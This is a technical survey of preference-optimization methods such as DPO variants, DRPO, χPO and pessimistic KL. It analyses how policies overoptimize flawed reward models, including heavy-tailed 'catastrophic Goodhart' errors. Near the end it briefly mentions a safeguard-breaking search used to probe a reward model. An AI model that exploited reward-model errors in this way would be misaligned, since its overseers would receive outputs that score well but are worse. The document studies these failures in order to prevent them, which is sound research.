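With an accurate reward model and full optimization, two-stage RLHF cannot lower the true reward, however limited the policy is. The starting policy is always available at no penalty, so any policy that replaces it must earn at least as much reward. DPO has no such guarantee. But when preferences form a cycle or raters have different needs, the guarantee for two-stage RLHF applies only to the fitted reward, which may not reflect what people want.

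The paper's fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ to the implied reward of every response in the data. Without a constraint, these numbers could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore penalizes any δ that would change the policy that two-stage RLHF chooses, which in the example means that A and B must have the same δ. The true rewards then fit exactly with θ = −0.5, a δ of 2.5 for A and B, and a δ of 1 for C, whatever the mix of pairs. This θ is still not as low as in the two-stage solution, where it is close to −1. The proof that AuxDPO matches two-stage RLHF assumes a large β, which keeps the policy near the reference model.

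The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy was 25% before training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. When they trained on comparisons built from MMLU-Pro itself, the gap between the two methods was smaller, with DPO at 47% and AuxDPO at 52%. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, so these results show that AuxDPO trains a more accurate model, but they are weak evidence of whether people would prefer its answers.

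### Doubly robust preference optimization

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces DRPO, a method that does not use a reward. The paper defines a policy's total preference as the probability that raters prefer its responses to those of the reference model. DRPO looks for the policy that maximizes this probability minus the usual KL penalty. The difficulty is estimating a new policy's total preference from old comparisons.

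One way is to fit a model ĝ(y, y′) of the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ and average its predictions, which goes wrong if ĝ is wrong. Another is to reweight the recorded choices by w(y) = π(y | x)/π̂_ref(y | x), so that responses the new policy favors count more. That goes wrong if π̂_ref, the assumed source of the responses, is not the real one. DRPO combines the two. For a recorded pair y₁ and y₂, with z = 1 if the rater chose y₁ and z = 0 otherwise, it computes

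½ E_π[ĝ(y, y₁) + ĝ(y, y₂)] + ½ [w(y₁) − w(y₂)] × [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)]

and averages this over the data. The first term is the preference model's estimate, and the second corrects it by the model's errors on real choices.

Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, 75% of raters prefer A, and a new policy would produce A 80% of the time. The new policy's true total preference is 0.575. A useless preference model that always predicts 50% gives a first term of 0.5. The correct weights are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so on pairs with one of each, the correction averages ½ × 1.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. These are half of all pairs, and the correction is zero on the rest, so it adds 0.075 overall and brings the estimate to the true value of 0.575.

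If the preference model is right, z − ĝ averages to zero on every pair, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call an estimator doubly robust if it converges to the true value when either of two models is correct.

When both are wrong, the bias is at most proportional to the product of their errors. That product is small if both are nearly right, since two errors of 10% multiply to 1%, but the correction can make the estimate worse if both are badly wrong. If we assume in the example that the reference model produces A only 20% of the time, the weights become 4 and 0.25 and the estimate is 0.73, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.5.

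Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's responses know π_ref exactly, so the estimate converges to the truth whatever form people's preferences take, even if they are cyclic. Developers who use public datasets have to estimate π_ref, because the responses may come from several unknown models. The guarantee also requires π/π_ref to stay below a fixed limit. Xu and colleagues clip large weights to keep training stable, which brings back some bias.

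They also compare DRPO with the standard methods when Bradley–Terry does hold. Apart from terms that depend on β and the amount of data, the bound on the lost reward is proportional to the reward model's error for two-stage RLHF, to the error in π_ref for DPO, and to the product of both errors for DRPO. These are only upper bounds, so they do not prove that DRPO does better in any particular case.

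To test the estimator, Xu and colleagues had a sentiment classifier rate film reviews, so they knew the true total preference was 0.681. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference model with one that had not been fine-tuned, or both. The error became small as the data grew if at least one model was correct, but when both were wrong it was much larger and hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

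They then trained models to summarize Reddit posts from TL;DR, using a reference model that probably differed from the one that produced the data. With GPT-4o as the judge, DRPO's summaries beat those of conservative DPO in 63.5% of comparisons, those of the unbiased loss in 65% and those of Dr. DPO in 72.5%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the choice of preference model mattered more. With a Bradley–Terry model, DRPO won 57% of comparisons against two-stage RLHF and was about level with DPO. With a more general preference model, it did best of the methods they compared.

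Even without Bradley–Terry, DRPO still combines raters' votes by a Borda count. A policy's total preference is the average chance that its responses beat one from the reference model, so each rival response is weighted by how often the reference model produces it. In the college example, DRPO would still leave out the Pell Grant.

### Less variance, and the contrast with GVI

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the simple reward model and use a more flexible preference model only to stabilize the fit. They subtract the expected loss under the flexible model from the usual loss on each recorded pair, and add the expected loss under the same model on fresh pairs drawn from π_ref. If the recorded pairs also came from π_ref, the two changes cancel on average, so the best-fitting parameter stays the same,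 but the estimate depends less on which pairs were sampled.

Their theorem splits the lost reward into one part due to the wrong model class and another due to variance, and the method reduces only the variance part. In the cycle, it would still reach equal rewards, but with fewer comparisons. If the reward model is correctly specified, the method gains nothing in large samples. On Anthropic's dialogue data, a GPT judge preferred the method's responses to DPO's 78% to 81% of the time and to Dr. DPO's 53% to 64% of the time, depending on how randomly the models sampled their answers.

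Both methods rely on knowing where the compared responses came from. GVI uses no such knowledge and does not try to recover the truth. When the model is wrong, a new loss only changes which wrong parameter the fit settles on. In the cycle, the exact density power loss with γ = 2 gives three equal rewards, just as the log loss does. The training loss of Hölder-DPO has no minimum there. It keeps falling as the model becomes more certain that A is better than B and B better than C, and the two thirds of raters who prefer C to A end up looking like flipped labels. (By symmetry, training could equally well sacrifice either of the other two majorities.)

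GVI's approach works better when the labels themselves are corrupt, because a doubly robust estimator treats the recorded choices as the truth. In the earlier example of a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, DRPO with a known π_ref converges on the recorded 74%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a preference model that allows for noisy labels would probably improve their results. With the right π_ref and enough data, however, the correction term would pull a correct prediction of 90% back to 74%. It would also undo a preference model's correction for a bias that all raters share.

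## Responses the data barely cover: the chi-squared penalty

A reward model learns from comparisons of responses that the reference model produced. If the reference model rarely gives a certain kind of response, few comparisons include it, and the reward model's score for it is mostly a guess. Training then favors responses with high scores, so it tends to favor those whose guessed scores are too high. This can happen even if every rater is honest, every label is correct and Bradley–Terry holds.

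*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. Its method, χPO (chi-squared preference optimization), strengthens the penalty by changing one line of DPO.

### A guess about a rare response

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a single prompt.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward |
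|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The developers know that one of B and C is excellent and the other is worthless, but only comparisons that include B or C can reveal which. With ten comparisons, there is a 12% chance that neither response appears. Both possibilities then fit the data equally well, and the reward model may settle on the wrong one, as in the last column. With β = 0.1, the penalties lead to these policies:

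| Penalty | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| KL | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Chi-squared | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Chi-squared plus KL (χPO) | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

The KL policy multiplies the odds of C against D by exp(10), or 22,026. Under the chi-squared penalty, probability grows only linearly with reward, so C gains much less.

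The KL policy also makes A much rarer, although raters saw A often and usually preferred it to D. Researchers have repeatedly seen DPO lower the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its training data. In this example, the lost probability goes to a response that raters never compared.

A larger β would help the KL policy, but its average true reward peaks at about 0.34, at β = 0.55. The chi-squared policy peaks at 0.42, at β = 0.3. Always choosing response A would give an average of 0.5.

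The protection lowers the reward when the guess is right. If C really were the excellent response, the KL policy at β = 0.1 would earn 0.97 and the chi-squared policy only 0.66. If the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, both policies average 0.5, so in this example the chi-squared penalty improves the worst case without changing the average.

Chi-squared does give a better average than KL if good guesses are rarer. Suppose we replace D with eight additional rare responses, so that there are ten, and we cannot tell from the data which one is excellent. A guess is then right one time in ten, and the averages are 0.13 for KL and 0.37 for chi-squared. This seems closer to the situation of a language model, which can produce a vast number of unfamiliar responses, most of them bad.

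### Measuring coverage

Huang and colleagues measure how well the data cover a policy π by the coverage coefficient

cov(π) = E_π[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)]

which equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence from π_ref. It is 1 for the reference model itself, 2 for a policy that always gives A, and 20 for one that always gives C. In the example, it is about 17.5 for the trained KL policy and 3.0 for the chi-squared policy.

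The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of such ratios. For a policy that always gives one response whose reference probability is one in a million, the coverage coefficient is a million, but the KL divergence is only 13.8. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for that policy is 0.69, so a mistaken reward advantage of 1 outweighs it.

Theoretical guarantees differ in how much the data must cover. Some require all-policy coverage, which means the data must cover every policy that training might choose, because the reward model could overrate any of them. Others require only single-policy coverage, where it is enough to cover the policy we compare the result with. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that standard RLHF and DPO depend on all-policy coverage.

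Methods with the weaker requirement are usually pessimistic, meaning they judge each policy by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data. A policy that the data barely cover then gets a low estimate, however high its fitted reward is.

### How far reward accuracy carries

The chi-squared divergence suits this purpose because it limits how much worse a reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on the reference model's. Let e(x, y) be the error of the fitted reward, let s be its root-mean-square size on responses from π_ref, and let w = π/π_ref. Then

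E_π[|e|] = E_ref[w |e|] ≤ √E_ref[w²] × √E_ref[e²] = √cov(π) × s

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the last step holds because E_ref[w²] = E_π[w]. The lemma that Huang and colleagues prove includes another constant factor and compares a response from π with one from π_ref, since Bradley–Terry determines only reward differences.

In the example, the fitted reward is off by 1 on both B and C, which together make up 10% of the reference model's responses, so s is 0.32. Under the KL policy, the lemma bounds the average error at 1.32, and the actual error is 0.94. Under the chi-squared policy, the bound is 0.54 and the actual error is 0.32.

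The lemma also explains why a chi-squared penalty works as pessimism. The fitted reward can overstate a policy's value by at most s√cov(π), while the penalty is (β/2)(cov(π) − 1). As coverage gets worse, the penalty grows faster than the possible overstatement, so the overstatement left after subtracting the penalty is at most s²/(2β) + β/2 for any policy.

### From DPO to χPO

DPO works because developers can solve the formula for the best KL-regularized policy for the reward. According to Huang and colleagues, Wang, Jiang and colleagues extended this step to other divergences in *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023), with a method known as f-DPO. If the penalty is β times E_ref[f(w)] for a convex function f, then the optimal policy satisfies

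r(x, y) = β f′(w) + a term that depends only on x

where f′ is the derivative of f. As in DPO, the last term cancels when we substitute this into Bradley–Terry. KL corresponds to f(w) = w log w, whose derivative is log w + 1, and this gives back DPO.

The recipe works only if the optimal policy never gives any response a probability of exactly zero. Chi-squared fails this condition, as B and D in the example show. Huang and colleagues therefore add the KL penalty to the chi-squared one:

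f(w) = ½(w − 1)² + w log w

The derivative is w + log w, so χPO replaces log w in the DPO loss with w + log w:

−log σ(β[w₁ + log w₁ − w₂ − log w₂])

Here w₁ is the ratio for the chosen response and w₂ is the ratio for the rejected one. The method also multiplies the bracketed difference by β and clips the result to a fixed range.

Suppose β = 0.1 and one response has a reward 1 higher than another whose probability stays the same. DPO makes the higher-reward response 22,026 times as likely as before, and χPO makes it 8.8 times as likely. The KL part of the penalty can have any positive weight, because it is there only to keep probabilities above zero.

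The general recipe does not reveal which divergence to choose. The contribution of Huang and colleagues is a reason to choose chi-squared.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy, and let n be the number of comparisons. The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − p, the policy π̂ trained by χPO satisfies

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √cov(π*) × s + β cov(π*) + s²/β

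up to constant factors, for every comparison policy π* at once. Here s stands for a bound on the reward error:

s = V e^(2R) √(log(N/p)/n)

The theorem makes four assumptions about the data and the candidate policies:

- Raters follow Bradley–Terry, with true rewards between 0 and R.
- Both responses in each comparison come from π_ref.
- The N candidate policies include the one that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty. This condition, called realizability, amounts to assuming that the model can express the true reward.
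- The reward differences that the candidate policies imply are never larger than V.

It also assumes that training finds the candidate with the lowest loss.

The first term in the bound is the reward error carried over to the comparison policy. The second is the loss from holding the policy back, and the third is the loss from overoptimization. A larger β raises the second term and lowers the third. The best β is proportional to s/√cov(π*) and leaves a shortfall of order √cov(π*) × s. But developers do not know the coverage of the policy they want to match, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Developers can set β proportional to s without knowing the coverage, but this weakens the bound to cov(π*) × s.

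The constants are also large. If R = 5, so that raters prefer the best response to the worst 99.3% of the time, the factor e^(2R) is 22,026. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model and note that earlier results contain it too. When preferences are nearly unanimous, a choice gives little information about the size of the reward difference.

The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much data a project needs. In the four-response example, where the rare responses become rarer as n grows, χPO's shortfall against always giving A falls like 1/√n. For KL with β below 1/(2 log n), the shortfall stays above a fixed amount. With a larger β, it stays above a constant divided by log n in a two-prompt version of the example. At that rate, halving the shortfall could require going from a thousand comparisons to a million, whereas at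 χPO's rate it requires four times as many comparisons.

Other researchers had tried to make DPO pessimistic by adding a term that rewards imitation of the reference model's responses. Huang and colleagues prove that this fails in the same example. The added term has the same value whether the model favors B or C, so it cannot ensure that the safer one is chosen. Earlier guarantees for this method assumed that the set of possible reward functions is convex, which does not hold for neural networks.

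### Summarization experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the TL;DR summarization dataset. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to compare its summaries with those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary, averaged over three training runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
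|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the standard DPO setup, with β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO did much better than DPO when training was longer or the penalty weaker. At the same β, it also stayed closer to the reference model in KL divergence. The experiment is good evidence that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β, but it does not show that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

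Most of the χPO runs also seem to have used a weaker penalty than chi-squared. Ratios of response probabilities can be enormous, which made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues tried replacing w in the loss with a power of w. The settings they list imply w to the power of ¼ in five of the six rows, and w itself only for β = 0.05 with two passes. With the ¼ power, the probability ratio can grow with roughly the fourth power of the reward advantage instead of linearly, which is still far slower than exponential growth. They say that similar guarantees hold, with slower rates. χPO also had two more settings to tune in each row than DPO.

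### KL with pessimism added

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows that KL can also work with single-policy coverage. Its algorithm subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each fitted reward and then applies the ordinary KL update.

In the four-response example, the data contain neither B nor C, so a pessimist would give both a low score. If both score 0, and we ignore the smaller deductions for A and D, the KL policy with β = 0.1 gives A 99% of the time and earns about 0.5, more than either chi-squared policy. The KL penalty did badly earlier because the fitted reward included a guessed score that hadn't been lowered for uncertainty.

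The proof relies on the fact that the trained policy falls short of the best KL-penalized policy by at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the two. Without pessimism, that intermediate policy could favor responses with large errors, so the data would have to cover it as well. If the adjusted reward never exceeds the true one, the average squared error is largest under the best policy, so the data need to cover only that policy.

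The result is a "fast rate", meaning that cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. Zhao and colleagues also prove that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable for KL.

For chi-squared they get the fast rate with neither pessimism nor any coverage condition. Their argument implies that the shortfall from the best chi-squared-penalized policy is at most

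s²/(2β)

This limit has the same form as the KL limit of δ²/(2β), but δ is the largest error on any response, while s is the root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses. Developers can reduce s by collecting more comparisons, whereas one badly overrated response is enough to keep δ high. In the example, s²/(2β) is 0.5. The chi-squared policy's shortfall of 0.32 is within this limit, but the KL policy's shortfall of 0.94 exceeds it.

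Zhao and colleagues confirmed the difference in simulations and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With the KL penalty, the shortfall depended on how well the reference policy covered the best choices, although on MNIST the gap faded as the data grew. With the chi-squared penalty, coverage made little difference once there was enough data.

These fast rates are consistent with the slower one for χPO because, like the earlier cap for KL, they measure the shortfall against the best *penalized* policy. To match a policy on true reward, developers have to weaken the penalty as data accumulate, which makes the rate slow again.

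Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out where this happens for problems with a finite list of prompts and responses. Let K be the number of prompts times the number of responses times the largest ratio of the optimal policy to π_ref. Apart from logarithmic factors, the shortfall of pessimistic KL is at most

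- K/(βn) if β is above √(K/n)
- √(K/n) if β is below it

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With K = 100 and a million samples, the two regimes meet at β = 0.01. The bound is 0.001 at β = 0.1 and 0.01 at β = 0.01, and it stays at 0.01 for any weaker penalty.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that pessimism also gives a fast rate for forward KL, which swaps the two distributions in the divergence. Forward KL mainly penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference model gives. It offers little protection by itself, since at β = 0.1 the policy would give the worthless response C a probability of 0.86.

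Explicit pessimism is difficult because it requires estimating the uncertainty. In a small problem, an algorithm can count how often each response appears in the data. A language model seldom produces the same long response twice, so most counts would be zero. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues points to approximations for neural networks, but Huang and colleagues argue that developers cannot faithfully implement such uncertainty allowances for large language models. χPO needs only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a response, and DPO already computes these.

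### When the feedback model is wrong

The guarantee for χPO covers errors due to limited data, assuming that Bradley–Terry holds and the model can express the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument applies to any reward error without these assumptions, but they are needed to make s shrink as comparisons accumulate. If 20% of labels are flipped and the loss does not account for this, s levels off above zero, and the bound on the shortfall levels off near √cov(π*) × s at best.

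The penalty also doesn't help if the reward model overrates a common response. Suppose the fitted reward in the example is 1 for D, 0.5 for A, and 0 for B and C. D is worthless, but it makes up 40% of the reference model's responses, so shifting probability to it incurs only a small penalty. With β = 0.1, the KL policy gives D with probability 0.99, and the pure chi-squared policy gives it with probability 1. Raters who share a taste for a common kind of bad answer would cause this error.

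Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences may form a cycle in which no response is best, so the goal has to change. Huang and colleagues look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. They prove that single-policy coverage is no longer enough. In their counterexample, the data cover the right policy well, but every algorithm can fail by a fixed amount no matter how many comparisons it has, because showing that no rival beats a policy also requires data about the rivals. A version of χPO that trains against itself does have a guarantee, provided the data cover a nearly best reply to any policy.

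### Divergences that are not penalties

Newer methods named after divergences do not necessarily offer χPO's protection. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) starts from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and favors those with above-average rewards. Its version, f-GRPO, trains the policy to separate above-average responses from below-average ones and measures the separation with an f-divergence.

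The divergence is therefore part of the loss. As in DPO, β log(π/π_ref) still ties the policy to the reference model, so developers can choose chi-squared for the separation without adding a chi-squared penalty. Haldar and colleagues prove that, with suitable choices and unlimited samples, repeated rounds lead to a policy that attains the highest available reward. This is good when the reward comes from a reliable check of a mathematical answer. With the mistaken reward in the four-response example, the policy would give C every time. For learned rewards, they recommend a hybrid that adds a loss on preference data, and report that it reduced reward hacking in safety training.

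### Why a new penalty can help with a wrong reward

GVI changes the penalty to deal with a wrong prior, while χPO changes it to deal with errors in the reward, which is part of the loss. The two approaches can be compatible because χPO uses the penalty to limit the damage from those errors while data are scarce, not to correct the reward. The best penalty weight β in its theorem shrinks like 1/√n, so with unlimited data the penalty disappears and the fitted reward alone determines the policy. If the assumptions hold, the fitted reward is by then accurate wherever the reference model produces responses.

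It can do so because π_ref is both the prior in the policy update and the source of the responses that raters compared. An ordinary prior does not indicate where the likelihood is inaccurate. In RLHF, responses with low probability under π_ref appear in few comparisons, so their rewards are less reliable. A penalty for moving away from the prior therefore also discourages responses that the data barely cover.

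This advantage disappears if the compared responses came from another model, as they often do in public datasets. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a simulation of this case. The best response was rare under π_ref, so χPO penalized it despite its high estimated reward and chose a worse response that was common under π_ref. The paper's own method, which bases its pessimism on an ensemble of models instead of π_ref, still worked.

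## Rare but extreme reward errors: where the KL penalty fails

A reward model can be accurate on almost every response and still give a few of them scores that are far too high. The harm those scores can do depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Let X be the proxy reward minus the true reward on a response from the reference model. This error is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while lognormal distributions and power laws, such as an error that exceeds t with probability t^−3, are heavy-tailed.

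Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no divergence

Their first theorem says that for any heavy-tailed distribution there is another with as large a mean as we like, at as small a KL divergence from the first as we like. To construct it, pick a high threshold t, raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, and scale down the probability of everything else to compensate. The values above the threshold are all larger than t, so this adds at least about c to the mean. The KL cost is at most about

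(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t))

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose P(X > t) = t^−3 for t of at least 1. The average error is 1.5, and the average of the errors above t is 1.5t. Raising the probability of exceeding t to 1/t then has these effects:

| Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | Added to the mean | KL cost | Chi-squared cost |
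|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1.49 | 0.08 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.002 | 5,000 |

The mean can also rise much more. With c = 100 and t = 1,000,000, it rises by 150 at a KL divergence of 0.003. If the tail were e^(−t) instead, raising the mean by 1 would require a KL divergence of 0.94 at t = 100 and 1.00 at t = 10,000, so a higher threshold would not reduce the divergence needed.

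Kwa and colleagues extend the result from distributions of rewards to language models. They multiply the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the response's proxy reward. The KL divergence between the new policy and the reference model then equals the divergence between their reward distributions. So if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy gets an arbitrarily high proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

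The true reward barely changes if its own tails are light. For a standard normal true reward, a policy at KL divergence d can raise its average by at most √(2d), which is 0.41 for the policy in the first row and 0.06 for the one in the second. This maximum gain goes to zero as the divergence does, even while the proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

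Changing β does not help. The formula for π* divides by Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, and this average is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed. The post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that the penalized objective then has no maximum.

### Light tails, independence and their limits

The second main result is more favorable to the KL penalty. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

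The formula for π* shows why independence matters. It weights each response by

exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) × exp(X/β)

If X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of quality and cancels. The true reward is then distributed as if developers had trained on it instead of the proxy. If V is standard normal, its average under π* is 1/β, no matter how noisy the proxy is. But the error still increases the KL divergence needed to reach the same true reward, by a factor of five if the error is normal with variance 4.

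This argument holds only if exp(X/β) has a finite average at every β. An error with tail e^(−t) counts as light-tailed, but that average is infinite when β is 1 or less.

Independence is the less realistic assumption, and Kwa and colleagues show that an unbiased proxy is not enough to replace it. In their example, V is standard normal and the proxy is exact except on mediocre responses, those with V between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality. But extremely high scores now come almost entirely from mediocre responses, so selecting for ever higher scores pushes the average true reward towards 1 instead of infinity. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but even among mediocre responses a high score favors the better ones.)

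El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same question without a KL penalty, by selecting the options with the highest proxy scores. The proxy and the true goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers if the error is independent and has a thicker power-law tail than the goal. They estimate that even a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal can become counterproductive when people keep less than the top 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also construct a case in which selecting on the proxy makes the expected goal infinitely bad, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every quality level. This happens because the error's tail is thickest for terrible options.

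Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out two cases where the goal and the error depend on each other. If they are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for the proxy still raises the goal without limit. In the other case, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. Selection then drives the goal to its minimum, and surprisingly, it does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

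Dependence may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall during training. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they examined, and light tails combined with independence should have prevented that fall. They suggest that responses with large errors tend to have features people dislike, although they cannot rule out that the reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavier tails.

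### The moment that each penalty needs

The first theorem relies on a weakness specific to KL. Other divergences can limit how far a policy raises the average error while requiring weaker conditions on the tail than KL does.

For KL, the identity used to derive π* gives a bound if we put X in place of the reward and 1/a in place of β:

E_π[X] ≤ (1/a) × (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(aX)])

This holds for any a > 0, but it is useful only if exp(aX) has a finite average for some such a. This condition is called having an exponential moment, and heavy-tailed errors don't meet it.

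For chi-squared, let μ be the average error under the reference model. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind χPO, applied to X − μ, gives

E_π[X] − μ ≤ √(2 × chi-squared) × (standard deviation of X)

So the error only needs a finite variance. In the t^−3 example the standard deviation is 0.87, and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.5 can raise the average error by at most 0.87.

Chi-squared is one of a family of power divergences, which measure distance by the average of w^α under the reference model, where w = π/π_ref and the order α is above 1. Hölder's inequality generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz to

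E_π[|X|] ≤ (E_ref[w^α])^(1/α) × (E_ref[|X|^m])^(1/m), with m = α/(α − 1)

A limit on the divergence of order α therefore limits the average error if the error has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). As α increases, the order of the required moment falls. When α is infinite, the limit is a cap on w itself, and the error needs only a finite mean.

| What the developer limits | What the error must have | Power-law tails t^−k covered |
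|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | An exponential moment | None |
| Power divergence of order 1.5 | A finite third moment | k above 3 |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | A finite variance | k above 2 |
| Power divergence of order 3 | A finite moment of order 1.5 | k above 1.5 |
| The ratio w | A finite mean | k above 1 |

The construction from the first theorem shows that these conditions are not just artifacts of the proof. With a tail of t^−k, raising the probability of exceeding t to 1/t adds about t^(k(α−1)−α) to the average of w^α. This amount goes to zero as t grows whenever k is below α/(α − 1). For example, if the tail is t^−1.5, the variance is infinite and chi-squared fails as KL does. At t = 10,000, a policy can add about 3 to the average error with a chi-squared penalty of only 0.005.

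The same conditions determine whether a penalized objective has a solution. Suppose all responses are equally good and differ only in an error with tail t^−3. The KL policy then does not exist at any β, while the chi-squared policy exists at β = 1 and raises the average error by the error's variance, 0.75.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy under a limit on the Rényi divergence, which increases with the average of w^α. It assumes that the same moment, of order α/(α − 1), is finite. The policy gives no probability to responses whose reward is below a threshold, and weights the others by their reward's distance above it, raised to the power 1/(α − 1). The paper's bound on the reward gain covers tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), which are heavy when θ is below 1. It doesn't cover power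 laws, but the Hölder bound does if the required moment is finite.

Statisticians had already met this problem in PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the error of a weighted mixture of predictors on new data using the mixture's divergence from a prior. *Simpler PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Hostile Data* (Alquier and Guedj, 2016) replaced KL with a more general divergence to obtain bounds for heavy-tailed observations.

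All these inequalities limit how much the error can inflate the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound on the true reward instead. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference model's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × 2 × chi-squared))

This requires a positive correlation and finite variances, but not independence. For example, with ρ = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 0.5, a policy that gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward must gain at least 0.375 of true reward. If a policy gains less than 0.6 of proxy reward, its true reward may not improve.

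In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model provided the true reward. With the best penalty strength for each method, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL, compared with 16.37 before training and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across KL runs, so the experiment is better evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared over KL.

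### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Nobody can observe the error directly, so Kwa and colleagues examined the proxy reward. If the proxy reward is light-tailed, the error probably is too, although heavy tails in the error and the true reward could in principle cancel out.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The Hill estimator, which infers a power-law exponent from the largest observations, gave about 0.20 over part of its range, which would imply a tail of about t^−5. But the estimate fluctuated elsewhere, and they considered the result consistent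 with light tails. The Llama texts are also more relevant than random tokens because they resemble what a reference model would write.

Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed to break models' safety training. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average text, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average score by 0.026 points at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same KL divergence, a developer could keep only the best of about 1.7 million ordinary responses. The search found no sequence that would greatly raise the average score at a small KL divergence, but it covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

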